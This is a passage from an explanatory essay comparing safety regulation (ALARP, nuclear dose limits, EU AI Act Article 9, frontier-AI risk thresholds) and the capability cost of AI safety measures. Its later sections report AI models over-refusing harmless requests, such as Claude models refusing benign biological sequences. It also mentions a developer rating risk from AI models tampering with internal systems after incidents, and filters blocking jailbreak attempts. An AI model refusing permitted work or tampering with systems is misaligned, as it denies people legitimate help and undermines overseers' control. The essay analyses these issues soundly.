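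Estimates of harm may be too low, because engineers can leave out accidents that nobody has thought of, and the company that would have to pay for a safety measure usually also chooses the assumptions. If the regulator could tell how far off an estimate was, it would be better for the company to correct it and then weigh costs and harms equally, as an economist might suggest. Often the regulator can't tell, because the company knows far more about its own machines.

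A fixed factor is still a crude correction. It penalises companies equally, whether they have counted every injury or left out most of them. A company that knows the regulator will multiply its estimate of harm by 3 can cancel the effect by reporting a third of the harm. HSE already deals with the problem more directly, by making companies prove their figures and test their assumptions.

### A ratchet in nuclear regulation

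In 2025 the British government asked the economist John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, to lead a taskforce on nuclear regulation. His report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), concluded that the requirement to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) sometimes works as a "ratchet", pushing risks ever lower even when the benefit is negligible or the cost disproportionate. He thought companies and regulators had come to focus on "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable".

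Several incentives push in that direction. Regulators get the blame for an accident but no reward for cheaper electricity. A nuclear company often finds it easier to add another control than to argue that it has done enough, and much of the industry faces too little competition to worry about the expense. Inspectors then treat the latest plant's safety features as good practice and expect them in the next one.

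ONR's targets for radiation doses are part of Fingleton's evidence. They rely on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation carries some risk of cancer and that the risk rises in proportion to the dose. On this model, each millisievert adds about 0.005% to a person's lifetime chance of a fatal cancer. Dividing HSE's broadly acceptable risk, a 1-in-a-million chance of death a year, by the risk per millisievert gives

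0.000001 ÷ 0.00005 = 0.02 millisieverts a year,

which is ONR's present objective for people outside a nuclear site. A transatlantic flight gives a passenger about four times as much. ONR also lowered its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although by its own account the estimates of risk had hardly changed. That is a clear case of a ratchet, since the industry's success in reducing doses became the reason to ask for lower ones.

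Fingleton also points out that the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. The target is small by comparison, but that doesn't show it is too strict. If the linear model is right, an extra 0.02 millisieverts adds the same risk whatever dose a person already receives. Whether that extra dose is worth preventing depends on how much it would cost to prevent.

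Defenders of the targets say that inspectors use them only to decide when to stop asking for more safety improvements. Fingleton replies that companies and inspectors treat the targets as goals because ONR also describes them as reflecting modern standards.

Fingleton's examples do less to support a factor of 1. When Hitachi-GE, a reactor manufacturer, sought British approval for its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, some inspectors objected to the height at which the plant would lift its spent fuel. They cited a 30-centimetre limit from Sizewell B, a different type of reactor. One alternative needed a ramp in a 230-metre-long structure. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense. But Fingleton calls the alternatives "grossly disproportionate", so the existing test, properly applied, would have ruled them out.

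The same reactor got expensive air filters that reduced radiation by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, then under the linear model a person who received the full reduction would have a 1-in-200-million smaller chance of a fatal cancer. At HSE's value for a fatal injury, this is worth about a penny a year. Multiplying the benefit by 10 would still justify spending only about 11p a year on each person, so it does not explain why the manufacturer added the filters.

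A fixed factor does not create a ratchet by itself, because each further reduction in risk prevents less harm, and eventually the cost exceeds any fixed multiple of the benefit. Fingleton says that in practice the nuclear industry uses a factor of 10 for risks at ONR's upper level and 1 for risks at its lower level, so it is already supposed to weigh costs and harms equally when risks are very small. He also found that most companies argue their case in words and seldom calculate the costs. His proposal that they use cost-benefit analysis more often would deal with the ratchet whether the factor was 1 or 3. Under existing law, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months on one programme by arguing for less elaborate earthquake protection.

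Fingleton's most striking examples of wasted money come from wildlife law. Fish protection at the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station has cost £700 million. The developer's modelling suggests this will save one salmon about every 12 years, along with larger numbers of some other fish. Removing a weir from the River Monnow cost £100,000 and reopened 160 kilometres of habitat. The comparison is a good reason to ask what else the money could do, but ALARP did not require the fish protection.

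### Replacing or defining gross disproportion

Fingleton wanted Parliament to stop asking whether a sacrifice is grossly disproportionate and to ask what is proportionate to the risk. He considered the case law inconsistent. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk* links the proposal to the Supreme Court's criticism of the word "gross" in *Baker*. Under Fingleton's version, a court or regulator would consider:

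- the nature of the hazard and how likely it is to occur
- how badly it could hurt people, and how many
- the cost, time and difficulty of the safety measure
- official guidance
- whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity.

This is not quite a factor of 1, because the list has no rule for weighing its items against one another. Inspectors could disagree about what is "proportionate" as easily as about what is "gross", so the new test might be just as open-ended. But it would remove the explicit bias towards safety. The last item could also let a regulator consider what other people lose when a company gives up an activity, whereas HSE now counts only the duty-holder's own costs.

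Fingleton calculates that one of Hinkley Point C's reactors could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing electricity from gas. Regulators cannot take this into account in individual decisions, but he thinks the government should when it decides how much nuclear risk people should tolerate. He sees that decision as a judgement about what society values, which ministers had left to the regulators. He recommended that the government define tolerable risk and direct the Office for Nuclear Regulation to treat any broadly acceptable risk as being "as low as reasonably practicable" unless there were "strong and compelling reasons" not to.

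Before the review came out, ONR (2025) told the taskforce that it supported the government's nuclear programme, but stressed that its legal responsibility to assess safety independently remained central. The two positions are partly compatible, because ministers could set the standard and leave ONR to judge whether each plant meets it. But a minister who wants a particular power station built has a reason to choose a standard that it can meet.

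### The government's response

In March 2026 the UK government supported all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations, but it changed the two most relevant here. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, whereas Fingleton wanted to replace the test. It also promises that the change will maintain the current level of protection for workers and the public. A factor of 1 would be hard to reconcile with that promise, because it would allow companies to refuse some measures that the law now requires.

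The government chose to appoint an independent expert panel on tolerability before issuing any direction to ONR. The panel was to define terms such as "broadly acceptable" for the nuclear industry by June 2026, and regulators would then apply its advice "as appropriate". If that did not produce the result Fingleton wanted, the government would take further action. It ruled out changing the legal dose limits, the linear no-threshold model or HSE's three regions of risk. It also said it would legislate to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth in its decisions.

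*A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, asks how much independence regulators may lose under these reforms. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex go further in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), accusing the government of playing down safety risks and of never comparing nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. Their second objection weakens the carbon argument, because delaying a reactor would cause much less pollution if wind farms took its place instead of gas.

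The work soon fell behind schedule. The King's Speech in May announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill to carry out recommendations from the review, according to White & Case's *What proposed reforms could mean for new nuclear in the UK* (2026). On 27 July, ONR published its draft safety principles while still waiting for the expert panel's findings. Wangmo of the trade magazine *Utility Week* reported on 30 September that the promised definitions of risk were more than 90 days late. She cited an analysis by the Centre for British Progress that found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations.

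The government had planned to consult on the meaning of "grossly disproportionate" by the summer and to finish changing the law by the end of 2026. ONR's July draft left the legal test to the regulator's existing guidance. The whole programme is due by the end of 2027, and *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reported in late November that the government still planned to meet that deadline.

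### The American proposal

The United States may stop requiring companies to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a rule that ONR considers broadly equivalent to ALARP. The rule applies even when doses are already below the legal limits. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, proposed to abolish ALARA but keep its dose limits. *US looking at easing restrictions on radiation exposure* (Dobkin, 2026) reports that the NRC would replace ALARA with a "graded approach" to managing doses, based on the risk and the circumstances. Some workers could also receive higher doses in special circumstances, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026).

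The complaints about ALARA resemble Fingleton's. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist whom Brumfiel quotes, calls the principle "a fair idea" that in practice forced companies into ever stricter measures. The American Nuclear Society's *INL makes a case for eliminating ALARA and setting higher dose limits* describes a similar argument from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The NRC has taken up the laboratory's proposal to eliminate ALARA but, for most people, not its proposal to raise dose limits.

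Others think the NRC should repair ALARA, which a presidential order had directed it to reconsider along with the linear no-threshold model. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Reconsidering US Radiation Protection Framework Under Executive Order 14300* points out that the word "reasonably" already requires companies to balance costs against benefits. Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Don't scrap ALARA—modernize it*, argue that the politics and law around radiation have changed but the science has not.

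Abolishing ALARA would loosen the rules more than weighing costs and harms equally would. Suppose a plant gave each of 1,000 neighbours a dose just below the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, though few plants would come close to that. On the linear model, each neighbour would face a 1-in-20,000 chance of a fatal cancer from each year's dose. At HSE's value for a fatal injury, the total harm would be about £113,000 a year. Under the Hand formula, the company would have to buy a filter that removed the dose for £50,000 a year. If ALARA were abolished and the company had to meet only the limit, it would not have to buy the filter. Whether it would have to under the graded approach depends on what that approach requires of companies below the limit.

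The limits would therefore matter more than they do now. In *CBG Comments on NRC Proposed Rule* (2026), sent in September while the rule was still a proposal, the campaign group Committee to Bridge the Gap objects that the public limit is 35 years old and the workers' limit nearly twice as old. It adds that scientists have since found radiation to be more harmful than they thought. The American limit for workers is 50 millisieverts a year, compared with 20 in Britain. On the linear model, a year at the American limit carries a 1-in-400 chance of a fatal cancer, compared with 1 in 1,000 at the British limit, which is also HSE's tolerability limit for workers.

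## Fixing limits in advance, or reducing risk as far as technically feasible

The British duty and an equal weighing let a company leave a risk in place if removing it would require a large enough sacrifice. Some lawyers and AI researchers think the limits on certain harms should not be recalculated for every product. One alternative is to set a maximum level of risk before development begins. Another is to require companies to reduce risk as far as technology allows, however large the sacrifice.

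Such rules are most attractive where a calculation would be easy to distort. A company that has spent heavily on training a model has a strong incentive to find the model's risks acceptable, and a limit set beforehand makes that harder. Rules also help where harms are difficult to value in money. HSE can put a figure on a fatal injury, but it is much less clear what figure to put on the harm done when recruitment software rejects a qualified applicant because of her sex.

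### Ceilings in other industries

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines ceilings on risk in other industries before asking whether AI companies should have them. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet that flew 10 million hours a year would average one such failure a century. The British tolerability limits for workers and the public are also ceilings.

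Whoever sets a ceiling still has to weigh harm against usefulness, but does so once for a whole class of activities, and before a particular company's investment is at stake. Koessler and colleagues accept that a regulator can justify a higher ceiling for an activity that has large benefits or whose risks are expensive to reduce.

Existing ceilings give little guidance on where to set a new one. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. The acceptable likelihood ranged from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Some of this 100,000-fold difference may reflect what each limit covers, such as a single tunnel or a whole transport network. Most regulators seem to have copied their ceilings from elsewhere, and few calculated them from costs and benefits.

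### Article 9 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, came into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses and places duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that influence who gets a job, a university place or a public service. A provider is usually the company that developed the system. *Article 9*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider to look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights for as long as the system is in use.

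The fifth paragraph contains two tests. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through the system's design and development. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must also be "judged to be acceptable".

Suppose a company finds that its recruitment software ranks women too low. It must first try to correct the fault, perhaps by retraining the software on better data. If some bias remains, it may need controls, such as a recruiter who reviews every rejection. It must also give employers the information they need to use the software properly, but it can't just warn them about the bias instead of trying to correct it.

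A system can pass either test and fail the other. The company might do everything feasible to reduce bias and still have software too biased to sell. Or the bias might already be acceptable when an engineer finds a way to reduce it further. Read literally, the paragraph in Article 9 requires the company to make that change too, even if it doubles the software's price or makes it much slower. The paragraph does not mention money or lost usefulness.

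Neither test includes a number, and the words "is judged" don't specify who judges, though in practice the provider will usually judge first. Within Article 9, the eighth paragraph comes closest to a ceiling fixed in advance. It requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" but doesn't set the thresholds. The recruitment company might decide before testing that the software may wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants, and that this rate may differ only slightly between men and women.

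Other parts of Article 9 are less strict. The third paragraph limits the article to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or by giving users technical information. The fourth mentions an "appropriate balance" in carrying out the Act's requirements. A company could use either phrase to argue that cost matters. The argument from the third paragraph is weaker than it looks, because that paragraph covers which risks a provider must deal with, while the required level of reduction is set in the fifth.

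Providers do not have to comply yet, because the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The delay gives Europe's standards committee time to publish technical standards. Regulators will presume that a company following these standards complies with the matching parts of the Act. The standards will probably not specify how much residual risk is acceptable, because that depends so much on what a system is for.

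### The dispute over the wording

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in 2021. The European Parliament voted for amendments in June 2023, and the two then negotiated the final text with the Council, which represents the member states.

| Version | How far to reduce risk through design | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, 2021 | "as far as possible" | "judged acceptable" |
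| Parliament's amendments, 2023 | "as far as technically feasible", with experts and outside stakeholders where relevant | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" |
| Final Act | "in as far as technically feasible" | "judged to be acceptable" |

Before the negotiations, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued for Parliament's version in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*. Their main evidence against "as far as possible" came from medical devices, where the same phrase had applied. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated the phrase as similar to ALARP. The standard's publishers then clarified that in Europe manufacturers had to reduce every risk "without there being room for economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about where a manufacturer should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers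 to keep their economic analysis in a separate document.

This history shows that the rule confused people and that some planned to evade it. It is weaker evidence about safety, because Fraser and Bello y Villarino do not compare how many patients the devices harmed before and after the change.

EU law on medical devices now specifies that reducing risk "as far as possible" means doing so without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. This definition prevents the most absurd results. For example, turning down the power of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current, would make it less dangerous, but a manufacturer need not turn it down so far that the unit no longer works. The Commission copied much of the medical wording into its AI proposal but left the definition out.

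Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that a developer can always add one more precaution, so every developer has to stop at some point. If the law forbids developers to mention cost, they will stop for reasons they don't disclose, or do whatever the rest of the industry does. Their example is Google, which announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted because it feared losing ground to OpenAI. If large companies' habits determine what is "possible", competition between those companies can lower the standard for everyone.

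Fraser and Bello y Villarino would have courts and regulators ask what is reasonable, considering how likely and how severe the harm is, what a precaution costs, and how much it reduces the usefulness of the activity, which for an AI system is capability loss. A speed limit of 5 kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths but make cars almost useless. They would not weigh these considerations equally, and would resolve uncertainty in favour of caution. They suggest ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a compromise between the Commission's wording and Parliament's.

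They also concede the serious objection that companies would make most of these judgements themselves and have a financial interest in finding precautions unreasonable. Under a strict rule, companies at least know that the regulator expects a great deal. To address the objection, they propose detailed guidance from a public body, with a say for the people the systems affect.

The final Act includes Parliament's "technically feasible" but omits its "reasonably" and its reference to experts and stakeholders. Parliament also wanted providers to weigh safety measures against a system's potential benefits, but Article 9 does not tell them to. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that "technically feasible" would be workable only if courts read it together with other references to reasonableness, the most direct of which is missing from the final Act.

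### Reading Article 9 as ALARP

*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* interprets the final text much as Fraser and Bello y Villarino had hoped. It matches the Act's categories to HSE's three regions of risk: banned uses to the unacceptable region, high-risk systems to the middle one, and everyday software such as spam filters to the broadly acceptable one. On this reading, a provider of a high-risk system would have to reduce risk until any further step was grossly disproportionate.

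This reading makes Article 9 much easier to apply and fits the general EU law principle that a measure should not go beyond what its purpose requires. But the words "grossly disproportionate" do not appear in Article 9. The comparison with HSE's regions is also loose, because HSE's top region begins at a measured chance of death, whereas the Act bans practices such as social scoring because of their nature.

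The comparison is more useful for harms that are hard to measure. Article 9 covers discrimination and loss of privacy as well as injuries, and it sets no numerical limit for either. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* suggests that other laws can supply a limit. If recruitment software still discriminated systematically after every correction, the residual risk would probably be unacceptable because people have a legal right not to suffer discrimination. Equality law would then set the limit, without any need to estimate how much harm the discrimination does.

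Legal scholars disagree about how much further a provider may go in weighing a system's usefulness against its risks. Some read "acceptable" as allowing the provider to give both equal weight, because the Act also aims to support innovation. Others doubt that the provider may weigh one against the other at all. Courts are unlikely to settle the matter until the duties apply.

### Risk thresholds for the most capable models

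Limits are harder to set for chatbots and other general-purpose models, because the same model can help with a school essay or a cyberattack. Koessler and colleagues distinguished three kinds of limit in 2024. A *compute threshold* is a number of calculations used to train a model. The AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations to identify models that may pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced models. A *capability threshold* is a dangerous ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A *risk threshold* is the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm.

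When Koessler and colleagues wrote their paper, leading AI companies had capability thresholds but no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. They thought a capability threshold set without such limits could be too strict, because a dangerous ability does less harm if few malicious people can use it. They proposed that companies first choose a risk threshold, then work out which capabilities would raise the risk above it.

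Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. Analysts expect five people a year to attempt an attack with the model's help, and estimate that this help would raise each person's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. The model would then add about 5 in 10,000, five times the limit, so the company could release it only with safeguards that cut the added risk by at least four-fifths. The capability threshold, above which a model needs safeguards, would be an increase of 1 in 50,000 in each attacker's chance of success.

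These numbers are invented, and Koessler and colleagues concede that real estimates are very unreliable. Few such attacks have happened, and while companies know what their models can do, governments know more about who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend letting risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them, and having companies rely mainly on capability thresholds until the estimates improve.

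A risk threshold also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having one assessor estimate the chance that an attacker obtains the materials, another the chance that they release the weapon, and so on. An assessor who sees only one step cannot easily steer the result. But small errors in the same direction multiply. If five assessors each underestimate the probability of their step by a fifth, the combined estimate would be about a third of the true figure.

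The limit can also become looser if a company divides the risk into parts and sets a separate limit for each. American regulators once set separate limits for the danger from debris, toxic gas and blast during a rocket launch, each of 30 in a million. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, close to the sum of the three. An AI company with twenty separate limits of 30 in a million could comply with all of them while exposing the public to a total risk of 600 in a million, six times the single launch limit.

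Competition can also weaken limits that cover only the risk a new model adds. Such limits make sense for dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks. But if a company may assume that its rivals will soon release equally dangerous models, its own model will seem to add very little risk. Every company could then excuse its recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless too.

### The EU's Code of Practice

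The EU has since turned some of these ideas into the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Anderljung was one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. The Code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

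A company that signs the Code must divide each of the main systemic risks into measurable tiers, defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must be one that the company's present model has not reached. The company must explain why its tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risks again.

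The company must also leave a safety margin because a model may improve after the tests, the tests may not reveal everything it can do, and users may find ways around the safeguards. Suppose a tier begins when a model can complete half the steps of a simulated cyberattack. If past test scores had been up to ten percentage points too low, the company might treat a score of 40% as reaching the tier. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but does not specify its size.

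CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable. It defends this arrangement because companies have to choose before they know how the next model will score, so they cannot quietly raise the limit when a release is at stake. This restricts when a company can set its limit, but a company that starts with a high limit can keep it.

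### Whether developers limit capability loss

A developer could also promise in advance to limit how much usefulness it gives up, for example by keeping its safeguards from blocking more than 5% of harmless requests. The Code requires a company's safety framework to include the tiers and the safeguards planned for each, but not a limit on how much those safeguards may reduce the model's performance. An introductory passage comes closest, encouraging methods of reducing biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

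METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has published a template for these frameworks. In the template, a developer decides whether a risk is unacceptable by considering test results, analysis of possible threats, the scale and probability of harm, and a safety margin, but not capability loss. Anthropic (2026) introduces its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, by stating that risk governance should be "proportional", but this does not by itself specify how much capability loss is permitted.

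There is a good reason not to set a maximum on how much capability a developer will give up. If a developer promised never to block more than 5% of harmless requests, and a dangerous model needed a filter that blocked 10% of them, the developer would be under pressure to release the model with too weak a filter. A limit on risk works only if the developer will give up whatever capability is needed to stay below it. Users therefore get no assurance about how much of a model's capability they will be able to use.

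Developers often describe the risk itself in words. The Code permits this, and gives "moderate" and "critical" as examples. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) calls the expected harm from known misalignment "low". The report also raised the company's rating for a group of smaller hazards, such as AI models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The change came after security incidents involving the company's models. The new rating shows that the risk has grown, but not by how much, so nobody could use it to decide whether a safeguard that slowed the company's engineers by a tenth was worth having.

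Between the previous report and that one, Anthropic also updated two of its own thresholds, one for AI that automates AI research and one for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. An update can correct a mistake or make a threshold stricter, but a threshold that a company can rewrite between models restrains it less than one fixed in law. The Code partly deals with this by requiring companies to record how and why they change their frameworks, and to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

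### Improvement below the ceiling

A ceiling gives a company that already complies no reason to reduce risk further, just as a harm limit does for a system in reinforcement learning. The Code has the same fault to some extent, because its safeguards are meant to keep risks acceptable. It adds only that appropriate measures will "often" have to match the state of the art.

The usual solution is to set a maximum level of risk and require developers to keep reducing risk below it. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) does this by combining tolerability limits with a duty to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Koessler and colleagues describe this combination as common in other industries and as an option for AI.

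Suppose the warehouse robots run on setting B and the disproportion factor is 3. If the ceiling on expected harm were £60,000, the company would already meet it, but would still have to move to C because of the duty to keep reducing harm below the ceiling. If the ceiling were £35,000, the company would have to move to D, even though the step from C to D costs £8 for each pound of harm avoided. It could stop at D, because the step to E costs £80 per pound. If the ceiling were £25,000, no setting would comply and the robots would have to stop.

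The combined rule ensures that precautions are taken when they require little sacrifice, and still rules out the worst risks. Its drawback is that somebody has to choose both a ceiling and a disproportion factor. A regulator could instead keep a single ceiling and lower it as technology improves, but this can become the sort of ratchet that Fingleton criticised in nuclear regulation.

### Feasible precautions that cost too much

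If the warehouse company had to reduce risk as far as technically feasible, regardless of cost, it would have to run the robots on E, although E prevents hardly any more harm than D. Even E might not be enough, since engineers can nearly always make a robot slower.

The wording of Article 9 offers some protection against this. Providers must reduce risk through "adequate" design, and their tests must ensure that a system performs consistently for its intended purpose. A robot that hardly moved would not serve its purpose. But these requirements rule out only precautions that make a system useless. A company could still have to accept a precaution that removed most of the system's value.

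Sometimes the lost capability would have protected people. Suppose a hospital uses software to decide which emergency patients to treat first. Having a doctor check every result would prevent some mistakes but delay everyone by ten minutes, and the delay might harm more patients than the mistakes would. A defender of Article 9 could reply that the delay is also a risk to health, so the provider has to count it. That reply works for the hospital, but not for cases where the only loss is money or convenience.

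Reducing one risk can also increase another. To check recruitment software for racial bias, a company may need to collect data on applicants' race, which puts their privacy at greater risk. The company cannot reduce both risks as far as technically feasible, so it has to decide how much of one to accept in order to reduce the other. The fourth paragraph of Article 9 seems to allow this by referring to an "appropriate balance", but it does not specify what balance is appropriate.

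A duty based on feasibility may also require too little when the danger is severe, because it depends on what engineers can already do. A company that has done everything feasible has met the duty, even if its model could still help someone start an epidemic. Article 9 avoids this for high-risk systems by separately requiring that the remaining risk be acceptable. Koessler and colleagues see a related advantage in risk thresholds, which let companies choose their own safeguards and reward them for finding cheaper and more effective ones. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold has to invent a better safeguard or keep the model off the market.

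## How much capability harm reduction costs in practice

The choice of test matters only when reducing harm means giving up substantial task value. If moving the warehouse robots from setting A to setting E cost £1,000 of task value, a designer's tolerance, the ALARP duty and an equal weighing of costs and harms would all lead to E. At the actual cost of £300,000, the three tests can lead to different settings.

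Making an AI model safer can reduce its capability in four main ways. The model may score lower on ability tests, refuse harmless requests, need more computing for each answer, or lack some functions altogether. Measured losses range from one harmless request in 2,000 to nearly every question in a subject.

### The alignment tax

Researchers often call these losses the "alignment tax". Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between a competent AI and one that robustly tries to do what its user wants, or the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". EA Forum's *alignment tax* lists a 2017 essay in which Yudkowsky argued that aligning an advanced AI would add a lot of development time, so the idea did not begin with test scores.

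LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts developers' time, extra computing and lost performance as parts of the tax. It describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to use an unaligned system, to the maximum tax, where alignment destroys all of the system's performance. For anything in between, Christiano distinguished persuading developers to accept the tax from finding methods that reduce it. ALARP and equal weighing are tests of how much tax to accept, while most research on language models tries to reduce it.

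An early measurement came from InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback and described in 2022. People preferred its answers to GPT-3's, but it did worse on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI reduced the loss by mixing some of the original training text into the new training. InstructGPT was trained to be helpful as well as harmless, so the loss can't be attributed to harm reduction alone.

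*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first thorough study of the tax. They too found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of different versions of a model.

### Lower scores on tests of ability

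*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a subtraction:

tax = score before safety training − score after safety training.

*Safety Tax* (2025) measured how much capability safety training removes from reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Learning to reason had made the models less safe, so the researchers trained them further on harmful requests paired with refusals. The models then gave fewer harmful answers, but reasoning accuracy fell by 15.16 percentage points in a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and by 14.64 points in LIMO, or about one fewer correct answer for every seven questions.

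The researchers also tried a milder set of safety examples, which another DeepSeek model had written. These seem to have damaged the first model's reasoning less, but they reduced its harmful answers less too. Both results fit a tradeoff between safety and ability, at least when safety training comes after reasoning training.

Other methods lose less capability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including using safety examples with shorter reasoning and freezing the parts of a model most important for reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports only a marginal effect on general ability from adding synthetic documents to a model's initial training text. The 15-point loss is therefore better evidence about one crude method than about safety in general. But the 2025 survey found a slight loss even with the better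 methods it covered.

An average score can also hide which users lose capability. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared six families of models before and after post-training, all the training that follows the first, longest stage. Every family lost between 1.4 and 5 correct answers for each one it gained. At 5 to 1, a net fall of 40 correct answers would consist of 50 losses and 10 gains. The models lost 8% of their earlier correct answers in the most widely used languages and 25.4% in the least used.

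Post-training also teaches a model to hold a conversation and follow instructions, so these figures don't isolate the effect of safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) tries to isolate it by comparing finished models with versions that lack the feature of the weights that produces refusals. The modified model only approximates one that never had safety training, because if safety training had damaged the model's reasoning in some other way, both versions would share the damage and the comparison would miss it.

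### Refusals of harmless requests

The most detailed figures on refusals come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which tested a pair of filters on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One filter checks the user's request and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. Both learn from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics. The baseline was the same model with its ordinary safety training and no filters.

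| Measure | Without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to obtain chemical-weapons information that the system blocked | 14% | 95% |
| Refusals in ordinary conversations | – | 0.38 percentage points higher |
| Computing needed | – | 23.7% higher |

The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Most of those users were not asking about chemistry. The filters wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which is written for graduate students. Chemists could therefore find the system exasperating even if the average user noticed no difference.

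The researchers chose the filters' sensitivity with the same kind of rule as slack, capping the loss in advance. They looked for the settings that caught the most attacks while wrong refusals rose by no more than 0.5 percentage points on one set of everyday conversations, with looser caps on two other sets. The figure of 0.38 therefore depends partly on how many wrong refusals Sharma and colleagues were willing to accept, and a stricter cap would probably have let more attacks through. The rate of wrong refusals also depends on which topics are forbidden. With rules from an earlier trial that covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well, the improved filters wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

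Over-refusal can also hinder safety work. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences for hazards and recorded how often each refused.

| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |

Sonnet refused harmless sequences almost six times as often as Opus. It also refused toxins more often, but that difference is within the margin of error, so most of its additional caution had no clear benefit. A laboratory could therefore prefer Opus without deciding how much capability to give up for safety. Even Opus's refusals were of doubtful value here, because refusing to examine a sequence does not establish that it is dangerous.

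*GMP* (2026), a test of how well models moderate online content, found a more extreme case. OpenAI's GPT-oss 20B failed to respond to more than 90% of the examples, usually by returning nothing, so a website could hardly use it to find abusive posts.

Developers' own reports can make over-refusal look rarer than some users find it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in June with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that the models very rarely refused harmless prompts about sensitive subjects such as users' wellbeing. Yet *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by Vals AI in which Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Both can be right because they cover different subjects. The card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, again reports few refusals of harmless requests, but it also says the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat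 more often than other recent Claude models. A low refusal rate is therefore good only if the rate of harmful answers has not risen.

### Extra computing

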